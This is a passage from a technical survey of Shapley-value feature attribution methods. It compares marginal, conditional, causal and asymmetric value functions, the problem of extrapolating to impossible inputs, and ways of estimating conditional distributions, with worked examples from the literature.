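Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose choosing by purpose. They recommend marginal values, which are "true to the model", for questions about how a particular model behaves, and conditional values, which are "true to the data", for questions about relationships in the world.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses lending as its example of when an explanation should be faithful to the model. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their means one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

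That result was almost certain in advance. In a logistic regression the log odds are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its mean removes exactly its marginal attribution, $\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$. The conditional ranking wastes some steps on features that have small coefficients but correlate with important features. The experiment shows what an applicant would lose by following the conditional ranking, but only if they could change one feature without affecting the others, and someone who takes a better job may also move house or borrow more.

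To test which values better explain the data, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. When they ranked the genes by Shapley value, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one at each position, and both did better than chance. If the Lasso drops a gene that matters but keeps a correlated one, the dropped gene has a marginal value of zero but still gets some credit under the conditional value.

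Changing the model worked about as well. With Elastic Net, a regression method that spreads weight over correlated features, the marginal values recovered more of the true genes than with the Lasso. Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants credit spread over correlated features can therefore choose a model that does this and still use the marginal value function. Both approaches give some credit to genes that merely correlate with the ones that matter, so the ranking is a list of candidates for further tests.

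Chen and colleagues consider "true to the model" the better choice for most uses of explanation methods, since the usual aim is to explain the model. Their distinction clarifies most of the dispute between Janzing and colleagues and Frye and colleagues, because a lender's programmer and a cancer biologist want different things from an explanation. The distinction is harder to apply when a loan applicant asks what would have happened if they had stayed in school longer, because that question is about both the lender's model and the world.

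### The objection to both

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) had argued a few months earlier that the choice is a "catch-22". Chen and colleagues wrote partly in response, but several of the objections still apply after an analyst has chosen a purpose.

Kumar and colleagues object that conditional attributions depend on which columns the analyst lists, as they did when body mass index was added to the list for the mortality model. In the salary data, where age is a copy of experience, leaving age off the list lowers the conditional attribution of the graduate's degree from 11.33 to 10.75. Their example has features A and B and a third feature C that always equals B. If B were a protected characteristic and C a harmless feature, two fairness audits of the same decisions would produce different numbers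 if only one of them listed C. Shapley's axioms don't determine what counts as a separate feature, so the analyst has to decide.

Their main objection to marginal values is that the explanation depends on how the model extrapolates. In their example, an engineer created one feature in a dataset by multiplying two others. Drawing that feature separately from its factors almost always produces an input in which it doesn't equal their product.

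Kumar and colleagues also find problems unrelated to correlation. If a model multiplies independent features that all have mean zero, $v(S)$ is zero for every coalition except the full one. All $d$ features therefore get the same attribution, $f(x)/d$, whatever their values. For two features with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. This is defensible, because the expected output is zero if either feature is missing, but it shows that equal changes to features with equal attributions can have different effects on the output.

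Attributions can also mislead someone who wants to improve their result. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one input, $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0, and a person with $x=1$ scores 2, so the input's attribution is +2. This score is the maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it, but the person might take the positive attribution as a reason to increase $x$. Both value functions give the same attribution because there is no other feature to draw. The example points to a limit of Chen and colleagues' lending case, since in a nonlinear model an applicant can't tell from even the correct marginal value whether to raise or lower a feature.

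Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general solution and recommend methods designed for specific uses. Their criticisms apply most strongly to the idea of a single importance score for all purposes. A programmer who wants to know which inputs moved a particular output relative to the average can still get a clear answer from marginal values, provided the model gives sensible outputs on the spliced inputs.

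### Adding a causal graph: a chain and a fork

Neither of the usual value functions depends on the direction of cause and effect. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this limitation with pairs of features that have the same joint distribution but different causal structures. In each pair, both features have mean zero, the expected value of $X_2$ given $X_1=x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$, and the model, $f(x_1,x_2)=\beta x_2$, uses only the second feature.

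In the chain, which is the bicycle-rental example, $X_1$ is the season and affects $X_2$, the temperature. In the fork, the model predicts hotel occupancy, $X_1$ is the temperature and $X_2$ is the season, so the arrow runs from $X_2$ to $X_1$.

All three methods give $v = 0$ when no feature is known and $v = \beta x_2$ whenever $x_2$ is known, so they differ only in $v(\{1\})$. In both structures, the marginal value function gives 0 and the conditional one gives $\alpha\beta x_1$. The causal value function matches the conditional one in the chain and the marginal one in the fork, because setting the season shifts the temperature but not vice versa.

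Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge differently. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but change which orders of joining count. In their main version, the average includes only orders in which known causes join before their effects. In the chain, the season always joins first and gets the full $\alpha\beta x_1$, and the temperature gets the remaining $\beta x_2-\alpha\beta x_1$. In the fork, the season again joins first, but it is now the feature that the model uses, so it gets everything. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=0.9$ and both features equal to 1, the attributions are:

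| Method | Chain: season (unused) | Chain: temperature (used) | Fork: temperature (unused) | Fork: season (used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| conditional | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| causal | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| asymmetric | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Heskes and colleagues compared marginal, causal and asymmetric Shapley values by explaining a tree ensemble's predictions of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., on two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December. The temperature was about 13 °C on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December, and the causal values reflected this by giving credit to both season and temperature. The asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on season. The best choice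 depends on what one regards as the normal alternative to such a day. Heskes and colleagues say that user studies should test whether people find the causal explanations more useful.

Frye, Rowat and Feige deliberately give up the symmetry axiom but keep the other three. If one feature completely determines another, they see no reason to split the credit evenly when the cause could receive all of it. They tested this on a model that used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, placing age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education, marital status and occupation. Sex had fairly small importance by the ordinary conditional measure but the largest by the asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features. It accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy.

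They also reverse the order for questions about discrimination. Two simulated universities admitted far more men than women. At the first, this happened only because more women applied to the more competitive department. At the second, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. They added the choice of department before gender, so that gender got credit only for what it added once the department was known. The importance of gender then vanished at the first university but not at the second. The method requires the analyst to judge, before computing anything, that the choice of department is a fair reason for the difference.

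Asymmetry has little effect without the conditional value function. With the marginal value function, a feature in a linear model contributes the same amount in every order, so restricting the orders changes nothing. Van de Wiel and colleagues argue more generally that an analyst who accounts for the direction of a dependence should also account for the dependence itself. They study colorectal cancer, where genes affect the state of the disease, which in turn affects survival. Genes often add little to a prediction that already includes the disease state, so they can look irrelevant. In one simulation, placing genes before the disease state in the order raised their importance from half to twice that of another feature.

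### What the analyst has to know

Asymmetric values require a partial causal order, which may be as simple as placing age before education. Causal values also require the analyst to explain the correlations among features left unordered. Heskes and colleagues give the example of obesity and sleep apnoea. Setting one affects the other if each makes the other worse, but not if a shared genetic predisposition causes both. *shapr* (2025) describes the shapr package, which computes both kinds of attribution. Users provide a partial order for either kind and, for causal values, specify whether each unordered group has a hidden common cause.

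The usual value functions are special cases of this scheme. When all features are in one group, the causal values equal the marginal ones if the analyst attributes every correlation to a hidden common cause, and the conditional ones if the analyst assumes that all the features influence one another. Someone who reads ordinary SHAP values as statements about the world has therefore implicitly made one of these assumptions.

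Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of their method, and recommend that an expert check them. Asymmetric values can also change abruptly when the analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. If the features are independent and evenly distributed, each gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst then declares that the first feature causes the second with a strength of zero, the asymmetric attributions change to 0 and 1/2. The symmetric causal values stay at 1/4 each, which is a good reason to prefer them when the order is uncertain.

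Both methods also require estimating conditional distributions, which is difficult. Even with a complete and correct graph, data on the observed features don't always determine the effect of an intervention.

### Correlation and causal context

Rozenfeld (2024) observes in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that, with two features, the conditional attribution is the average of two asymmetric attributions, one for a graph in which the first feature causes the second and one for a graph with the arrow reversed. In the table above, the unused feature's 0.45 is the average of 0.9 and 0. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional value function is fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation, and that the marginal one is preferable. On this view, spliced inputs are a practical problem of sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, which analysts can often reduce.

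Rozenfeld's algebra is correct, but it follows from the definition, since a Shapley value for two features is always the average over the two orders of adding them. It is an objection only if one reads the attributions causally. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues can answer that $p(y\mid x_S)$ describes what one can infer about the outcome from the features, just as one can infer something about the season from a thermometer that doesn't cause it. The objection does apply to anyone who uses conditional values to decide what to change.

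Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which knowing what the features reveal is itself confusing. A patient who may have diabetes eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The measured glucose is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes has a probability of 15% and is independent of breakfast. Even so, the conditional Shapley values for $C$ are negative when $C$ is high, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. The reason is that a large breakfast offers another explanation for a high glucose reading. Statisticians call this collider bias: two independent causes become correlated once one knows their common effect.

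Switching to marginal values doesn't help. The best possible model of $Y$ has log odds of about $0.4\,G-0.16\,C-43.7$, so it must give breakfast a negative coefficient. If a patient ate 25 units more carbohydrate than average, the marginal attribution of breakfast to the log odds is −4. This accurately describes the model, which has to correct the glucose reading for breakfast, but it is wrong as a description of what causes diabetes.

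Martin and Haufe's remedy keeps the feature under study as an observation but sets the other known features, the context, by intervention. The contribution of feature $j$ to a coalition $S$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)].$$

If an experimenter could set the glucose level directly, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, and knowing the breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. The method needs a causal graph that includes the outcome as well as the features. It also does not satisfy efficiency, because the contributions no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. It therefore measures a feature's relevance to the outcome, and an analyst who wants to divide up a model's prediction needs a different method.

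Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when the simpler experiment of changing an input reveals a cause in the world. They prove that the average change in a model's prediction when one binary feature switches from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed is nonzero exactly when that feature is a direct cause of the outcome, if four conditions hold: the data contain every relevant variable, the independencies in the data match those in the causal graph, the model gives the true conditional probabilities, and no feature is an effect of the outcome. The breakfast model breaks the last condition, since glucose is an effect of diabetes. When some variables are unobserved, features can look like causes when they aren't, and independence tests remove only some of these false positives.

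Analysts usually can't avoid this work by learning the graph from the data, because several graphs fit the same data. The chain and the fork have the same distribution of features, so no amount of data on season and temperature alone could distinguish them. Martin and Haufe stress that observations do not in general determine causal structure, and Frye, Rowat and Feige note that graph-discovery methods vary widely in performance. Cheng and colleagues' theorem requires less causal knowledge than a full graph. The analyst has to know only that none of the $m$ features comes after the outcome, while a full graph involves about $m^2/2$ pairs. Biologists may know, for example, that genes affect a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another.

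## What goes wrong when a model is queried on inputs that do not occur?

The marginal value function can be computed without a causal graph or a conditional distribution, but it requires the model's output on spliced inputs, which combine feature values from different cases. When features are correlated, many of these inputs never occur. The data don't determine what a model should output on them, so models that agree on every real case can get different explanations, even if all their outputs are sensible. The outputs may also be badly wrong, because no training example covers these inputs.

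### Models that agree on all the data

The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and their average agree whenever $x_1=x_2$, yet their marginal values in the earlier binary example are 1/2 and 0, 0 and 1/2, and 1/4 each. The differences come entirely from the two inputs that never occur, (1,0) and (0,1). Take any model with $f(0,0)=0$ and $f(1,1)=1$, and write $s=f(1,0)$ and $t=f(0,1)$. Half of the background rows are (0,0) and half are (1,1), so $v(\{1\})=(1+s)/2$ and $v(\{2\})=(1+t)/2$. The marginal values for the case (1,1) are

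$$\phi_1=\frac{1+s-t}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1-s+t}{4}.$$

The data do not constrain $s$ or $t$. If the outputs are probabilities, $\phi_1$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. If the outputs are unbounded, the two attributions can be any numbers that add up to 1/2. With $s=7$ and $t=0$, for example, the features get 2 and −1.5. The conditional Shapley values are 1/4 each regardless of $s$ and $t$.

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) shows the effect on more realistic features, using a loan model. The model's two inputs are age and life stage (young, middle or older), and age determines life stage. For real applicants, the model outputs 1 if the person is over 50 and 0 otherwise. For impossible combinations, such as a 35-year-old labelled "older", it adds a constant that depends on the life stage. The constant never affects a training or test case, but 31.8% of Kernel SHAP's coalitions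 produced impossible combinations. As the constant increased, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage above age for more and more applicants, although age alone decided every real prediction.

Frye and colleagues give the general argument. Suppose that $n$ features depend on only $k$ underlying quantities, apart from a little noise. The features then satisfy $n-k$ equations,

$$\Psi_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0,\qquad i=1,\dots,n-k.$$

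Adding a multiple of any $\Psi_i$ to any of the model's inputs doesn't change its predictions on real data, because $\Psi_i$ is zero there. With $n$ inputs and $n-k$ equations $\Psi_i = 0$, there are $n(n-k)$ independent ways to do this. Conditional Shapley values stay the same, but marginal ones generally change because combining feature values from different data points produces inputs that violate the equations.

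The salary data have three features but only two underlying quantities, the employee's age group and degree. The one equation is

$$e-\frac{14\cdot\text{age}-320}{15}=0,$$

which holds for the 25-year-olds with 2 years of experience and the 55-year-olds with 30. Subtracting the left-hand side from the experience input leaves $(14\cdot\text{age}-320)/15$ in its place. The result is the rewritten model from the previous section, which moves the graduate's 19.25 from experience to age.

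Real features rarely obey exact equations. If noise scatters some cases off the surface, a large enough sample will show what the outputs there should be, but no sample can do so if the equation is exact. With a smaller sample, the outputs there depend on the learning algorithm, as they did with the Lasso and Elastic Net on the correlated genes. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this dependence. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) note in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can have zero error on both training and test data and still have marginal values very different from those of the function it was supposed to learn.

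### Two networks trained on census data

Frye and colleagues tested the argument on census records of about 49,000 people, using 13 features and a neural network that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They compared this network with a second one that had the same test accuracy, 85%, and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero for the second network but not for the first. The conditional values were similar for both.

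The two networks disagree on 1.5% of cases and may give different probabilities on others, but the difference in the marginal value for sex is far larger than the difference in behaviour. A reader can correctly take the zero as a sign that editing the sex field would hardly change the second network's output, but would be wrong to conclude that this network treats men and women more equally than the first, because other features can carry the same information. A developer could exploit this deliberately, but two teams could also arrive at such a pair of models without intending to hide anything.

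### Extrapolation by forests, networks and regressions

The best simulations of how badly models behave on spliced inputs are of permutation importance, not Shapley values. To compute permutation importance, an analyst shuffles one column of the data and records how much the model's error grows. Shuffling keeps every other feature at its real value and draws the shuffled one independently of them. The marginal value function does the same for coalitions that contain every feature but one, so both methods query the model on the same kind of input. However, the size of an effect on one measure doesn't carry over to the other.

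Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients from 0 to 1.5. With 2,000 cases and independent features, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions all ranked the features correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked them above the other three features with a coefficient of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked all ten correctly. Larger samples removed the error at low correlations but only reduced it at high ones.

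To see why, Hooker and Mentch simplified the outcome to $x_1$ plus noise and added a second feature that was irrelevant but strongly correlated with $x_1$. No training cases had a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. In that corner, a tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. Some trees have leaves that stretch from the corner to cases where both features are high, and others to cases where both are low. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction in the corner depends on $x_2$ even though the outcome doesn't. Neural networks instead made predictions outside the data that varied widely from one training run to the next. Extrapolation only partly explains the forests' behavior, since Hooker and Mentch also found that trees split more often on correlated features because together they carry a stronger signal.

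If half of a forest's trees split on $x_1$ and half on its copy $x_2$, the forest outputs 1/2 at both impossible inputs, and the binary formula gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/4. These values correctly describe the forest, which does use both columns, but they poorly describe the process that generated the outcome, and Hooker and Mentch measured against that process.

Linear regression did well in these simulations because its predictions follow the same plane off the data as on it. Adding products of features can make predictions off the data extreme. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with all pairwise products to the Boston housing data, which have 506 rows and 13 features. It explained 92% of the variance in test data, more than their neural network or random forest. For a house valued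 at 8.8 and predicted at 6.0, the property-tax feature had a SHAP value of 448. The average value in the data is about 22.5, so the attributions must sum to roughly −16.5, and the other twelve features must together receive about −465. Some of the predictions used to compute these SHAP values were near −1,000.

A likely cause is that terms with large coefficients of opposite sign cancel on real rows but not on spliced ones. If so, the fitted model has the same non-identifiability problem, since many sets of large, cancelling coefficients would predict the real prices about equally well. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect on their neural network and random forest. A regression forest can't predict a house price of −1,000, because it averages prices from the training data. Its errors on spliced inputs are therefore harder to notice, and an analyst can't rely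 on absurd attributions as a warning.

### Outliers, abalone and digits

Frye and colleagues tested explanations on simulated outliers, so they knew what made each one unusual. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. They trained isolation forests, which detect outliers by how few random splits separate a row from the rest, and these reached 100% accuracy. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test with almost no noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations, computed from the true distribution, failed far less often.

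They trace the errors to the splicing, which creates new outliers. Suppose an outlier's first five features are 1 and its other fifteen are 0. If only the seventh feature is known, the marginal value function copies its 0 into every background row. Half of those rows are all ones, so each of these becomes a row with one 0 and nineteen 1s. A detector may well flag such a row, even though 0 is an ordinary value for the seventh feature.

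This alone doesn't necessarily make the ranking wrong. An ideal detector would output 1 if any two features disagree and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the noise and the few outliers in the background data, one known feature from the first five makes this detector flag half of the background rows, and one from the other fifteen makes it flag the other half. The first five therefore share 1/2 and get 0.1 each, while the other fifteen share the remaining 1/2 and get 0.033 each. The conditional values are 0.15 and 0.017, which separate the two groups more clearly, but both methods rank the right five features highest. The errors must therefore depend on how the actual forests score spliced rows, which their accuracy didn't measure.

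The test also counts some accurate descriptions as errors. A detector that only compares the first feature with the seventh would also find every outlier, as long as the noise is small. Its marginal values would be 1/2 for each of those two features and 0 for the rest. These values describe the detector accurately, but they would fail the test because features two to five get 0. The error rates are good evidence that marginal values often don't explain why a row is unusual in the data, but weaker evidence that the values misdescribe the forests.

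A third experiment averaged each feature's attributions over a whole dataset. When the attributions explain the probability that a model gives to the correct class, these averages add up to the model's accuracy minus the part that class balance alone would provide. A marginal average can mislead if it is read as the feature's share of the accuracy. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, were older than the median age, using eight features that included three lengths and four weights. The network was 78% accurate. One feature had a large negative marginal average, as if it had made the network less accurate, while the conditional averages stayed positive.

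Frye and colleagues attribute such negative values to the weight that the calculation gives to rare combinations. They illustrate this with disease severity, treatment and death, and a simple version with invented numbers helps to show what is going on. Half of the patients have severe disease, and 90% get the treatment that matches their condition, intensive for severe disease and light for mild. The risk of death is 0.2, plus 0.7 if the disease is severe, minus 0.1 if the treatment is intensive. A model that knows these risks exactly has these averages:

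| Value function | Severity | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0.217 | −0.023 | 0.194 |
| conditional | 0.140 | 0.054 | 0.194 |

Treatment has a negative marginal average even though the model's outputs are right for every combination, including the rare ones. This happens because intensive treatment lowers the risk but is associated with death in the data, since the sickest patients get it. Dropping the feature would slightly lower the model's accuracy, from 0.694 to 0.692. A negative average is therefore a good reason not to read marginal values as shares of accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the abalone network extrapolated badly.

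Spliced inputs are much more clearly strange when the data are images. Frye and colleagues studied a network that classified black-and-white images of handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Splicing two such images produces a scatter of pixels from both. They found that the network's marginal attributions came mainly from coalitions containing most of the pixels, where the splice still resembled a digit. With fewer known pixels, the network's output carried little information. The conditional attributions drew on much smaller coalitions and traced the pen strokes, while the marginal ones were fainter and more spread out. However, the conditional attributions may be clearer partly because they reflect what digits look like in general, so their clarity doesn't prove that they describe the network better.

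### Is off-manifold behaviour part of the model?

A defender of marginal values can reply that a model is defined on all possible inputs, and that a user may one day enter a combination absent from the training data. Suppose the salary company hires a 55-year-old graduate with only 2 years of experience. The original model predicts 43. The version that calculates experience from age predicts 85, because it assumes that a 55-year-old has 30 years of experience. The company could have detected this difference from marginal values, which credit experience in one model and age in the other, but not from conditional values, which are the same for both.

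This is a good reason to care about some off-manifold inputs, but not about all of them equally. When experience is the known feature, half of the marginal average comes from 25-year-olds with 30 years of experience, whom the company will never hire. The weights in the average come from the old data and do not depend on which changes are likely. If the company expects late entrants, it would learn more by running the model on them. Taufiq and colleagues allow for this by letting the analyst choose the region in which the model's behaviour should count. A wider region would include late entrants, though the analyst would still need evidence that either salary was right.

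*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which marginal values isolate the model's response to specific features but frequently use impossible inputs. In its study, analysts rated a different variant as the clearest, although it draws every absent feature separately and so produces even more impossible inputs. An explanation can therefore seem clear to its readers while relying heavily on such inputs.

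### How often the queries are impossible

Lee and colleagues measured how common such queries are in nine datasets, using three estimators of Shapley values. They looked for functional dependencies, which are rules that some columns determine the value of another, as age determines life stage. On average, 64% to 74% of coalitions led to at least one violation of these rules alone, depending on the estimator and the group of datasets. When they also traced rows back to the original database tables and applied the rules they found there, the figure rose as high as 93% in one group. The software finds many of the rules by searching the data, and apparent rules in a small dataset can be coincidences. Some of the violations may therefore be combinations that could occur but are absent from the sample.

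Lee and colleagues stress that whether the explanations change depends on the model's outputs for the impossible rows, which these percentages don't measure. They therefore compared the usual attributions with ones that respect the dependencies. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists of the top three features was 0.45, where lists that share two of their three features have a distance of 0.5. The change is considerable, but it exceeded their benchmark for random changes in ranking by only 0.06 on average.

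Even the part above the benchmark isn't all due to extrapolation. When the known features determine the value of an absent one, filling in that value credits them for the information they carry about it, much as the conditional value function does. This would change the ranking even for a model whose outputs were sensible on every input.

### Removing words and image patches

For text and images, the usual way to remove a feature is to replace it with something neutral, such as a placeholder word or a black patch, which amounts to a baseline value function. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested how neutral these replacements are on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. In one example, an image model correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan, even when shown only part of the relevant area.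 When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, its prediction changed to "healthy".

Their measure compares how often a model predicts each class on the original inputs and on inputs with features removed. If $q_c$ is the share of predictions for class $c$ after removal and $p_c$ is the share before, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

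which is zero if the shares stay the same. It can't tell a distortion from a reasonable response to lost evidence, since "healthy" is a sensible answer once the tumour is hidden. But the image model's shift towards "healthy" persisted when the researchers avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

The language experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and replaced words in its prompts with a placeholder. Fine-tuning the model on questions with about half of the words replaced should have made it used to such prompts, but the divergence was still 0.17 on one set of exam questions and 0.15 on the other. With natural logarithms, a model would have a divergence of 0.17 if it chose equally between two answers on normal questions and split 78 to 22 after words were removed. The same kind of retraining brought the divergence below 0.03 for all the image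 datasets and below 0.01 for all the tables. Leaving a value blank isn't necessarily safer than replacing it. The tree-ensemble software XGBoost accepts missing values directly, but using this option made the skew worse on two of the three tables.

Sridhar and colleagues also tried a simple linear correction to the model's output scores. On a question to GPT-4o-mini about a drug's side effects, the correction raised the importance LIME assigned to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and lowered the importance of "suprapubic" (the location of the pain). This change looks medically sensible, but it comes from a single question and no medical expert assessed it. Both language models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in the strongest models of late 2026 remains unknown.

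An earlier paper, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), compared ways of testing attributions for language models and found that different token-replacement methods gave inconsistent results. Rewriting the text so that it stayed natural gave more consistent results. Attribution methods also performed differently on models fine-tuned for the task than on general-purpose models used without fine-tuning.

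Even replacement words that fit the sentence can bring in meanings of their own, and the attribution then depends on which words the replacement method happens to choose. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) explains how BERT, a language model from 2018, classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Random replacements and replacements chosen to fit the other words both often misranked "plot" and "but". In one of the fitting replacements, "practice is fun but brief", the model's probability of a negative review was 0.51. Restoring "plot" lowered it to 0.03, so "plot" appeared to make the review much more positive. Yet in Lu's reference ranking, "plot" contributed more to the negative verdict than any word except "confusing". The problem is general, though this example covers only one short sentence and an old model.

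## How is the conditional distribution estimated, and what if the estimate is wrong?

The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs by giving the absent features values that can occur together with the known ones. The analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution of those values from data, separately for each coalition. With $M$ features there are $2^M$ coalitions, and only the empty and the full one are easy. That leaves 254 distributions to estimate for eight features and more than a million for twenty.

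The number of matching data points also falls quickly as more features become known. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank, which is unlikely to have even one customer with a credit score of exactly 3.879 and an income of $112,643. The estimators below differ mainly in what they use in place of exact matches.

Some of them estimate the distribution, draw values for the absent features, run the model on the completed inputs and average the outputs. Others skip the distribution and use regression to predict the model's output from the known features alone. Regression works because the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error:

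$$v(S)=\arg\min_c\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

### Exact matching

The simplest estimator averages the model's predictions over all rows that share the known values. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and with enough rows it converges to the right answer. Frye and colleagues could use it for the ten yes-or-no features in their drug data.

It breaks down when values are unique, as continuous measurements usually are. Suppose no other row shares any value with the case being explained. For every coalition except the empty one, the only match is then the case itself, so $v(S)=f(x)$. Whichever feature joins first adds the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the others add nothing. Each feature comes first in $1/M$ of the orders, so each receives

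$$\phi_j=\frac{f(x)-v(\varnothing)}{M},$$

whatever the model is. This is the equal credit that Sundararajan and Najmi warned about. Zhao and colleagues give an example with the model $10x_2$, two independent standard normal features and 100 rows. For the case (5,1), the correct attributions are 0 and 10, but exact matching gives about 5 to each feature.

### Gaussian and copula models

An assumption about the shape of the distribution lets every row contribute to every coalition. The first method of Aas and colleagues assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Given the known values, the absent features are then Gaussian too, with mean and covariance

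$$\mu_{\bar S|S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{\bar SS}$ contains the covariances between absent and known features. The first formula is a linear regression of the absent features on the known ones, and the second gives the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, if one equals 1, the other has a conditional mean of 0.9 and a conditional variance of 0.19. The analyst estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ only once. For twenty features, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ contain 230 distinct numbers, which determine all of the roughly one million conditional distributions.

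The Gaussian method misses any dependence that isn't linear. Suppose $X_1$ is standard normal, $X_2=X_1^2$ and the model outputs $x_2$. For the case $(2,4)$, $v(\{1\})$ should be 4, because $x_1$ determines $x_2$. But the two features have zero covariance, so the method draws $X_2$ as if it were independent of $X_1$ and estimates $v(\{1\})$ as 1, the average of $X_2$. The attributions are then 0 and 3, which are the marginal values, instead of 1.5 each, and the analyst couldn't detect the error from the output.

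A Gaussian model can also generate inputs that never occur, such as a negative income or, in the salary data, a degree of 0.3. The Gaussian copula avoids some of these. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the features depend on one another, separately from how each is distributed on its own. The method first converts each feature to a normal score,

$$V_j=\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\hat F_j(X_j)\bigr),$$

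where $\hat F_j$ gives the share of the data at or below a value and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. It then treats the scores as jointly Gaussian, draws the absent ones with the formulas above and converts them back with $\hat F_j^{-1}(\Phi(V_j))$. An absent income is now always one that occurs in the data.

The dependence is still Gaussian, so the copula also fails on $X_2=X_1^2$. It can't describe two features that are strongly dependent at low values and only weakly dependent at high ones. It also doesn't always beat the plain Gaussian method on skewed data. In the hardest simulation by Aas and colleagues, the error was 0.526 for the copula and 0.377 for the Gaussian method. Both methods require the analyst to turn categories such as occupation into numbers first.

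### Weighting similar rows

The third method of Aas and colleagues relaxes exact matching and gives more weight to rows that resemble the case. It measures the distance to each background row $x^{(i)}$ on the known features only,

$$D_i=\sqrt{\frac{(x_S-x_S^{(i)})^T\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-x_S^{(i)})}{|S|}},$$

and turns it into a weight $w_i=\exp(-D_i^2/2\sigma^2)$. The number $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. The estimate is a weighted version of the Kernel SHAP average:

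$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f\bigl(x_S,x_{\bar S}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the salary data, age has a standard deviation of 15, so the 25-year-olds are at a distance of 2 from the 55-year-old graduate. If only age is known, the older employees get a weight of 1 and the younger ones a weight of $e^{-2/\sigma^2}$. The average predictions for the two groups are 72.5 and 37.5, which gives

$$\hat v(\{\text{age}\})=\frac{72.5+37.5\,e^{-2/\sigma^2}}{1+e^{-2/\sigma^2}}.$$

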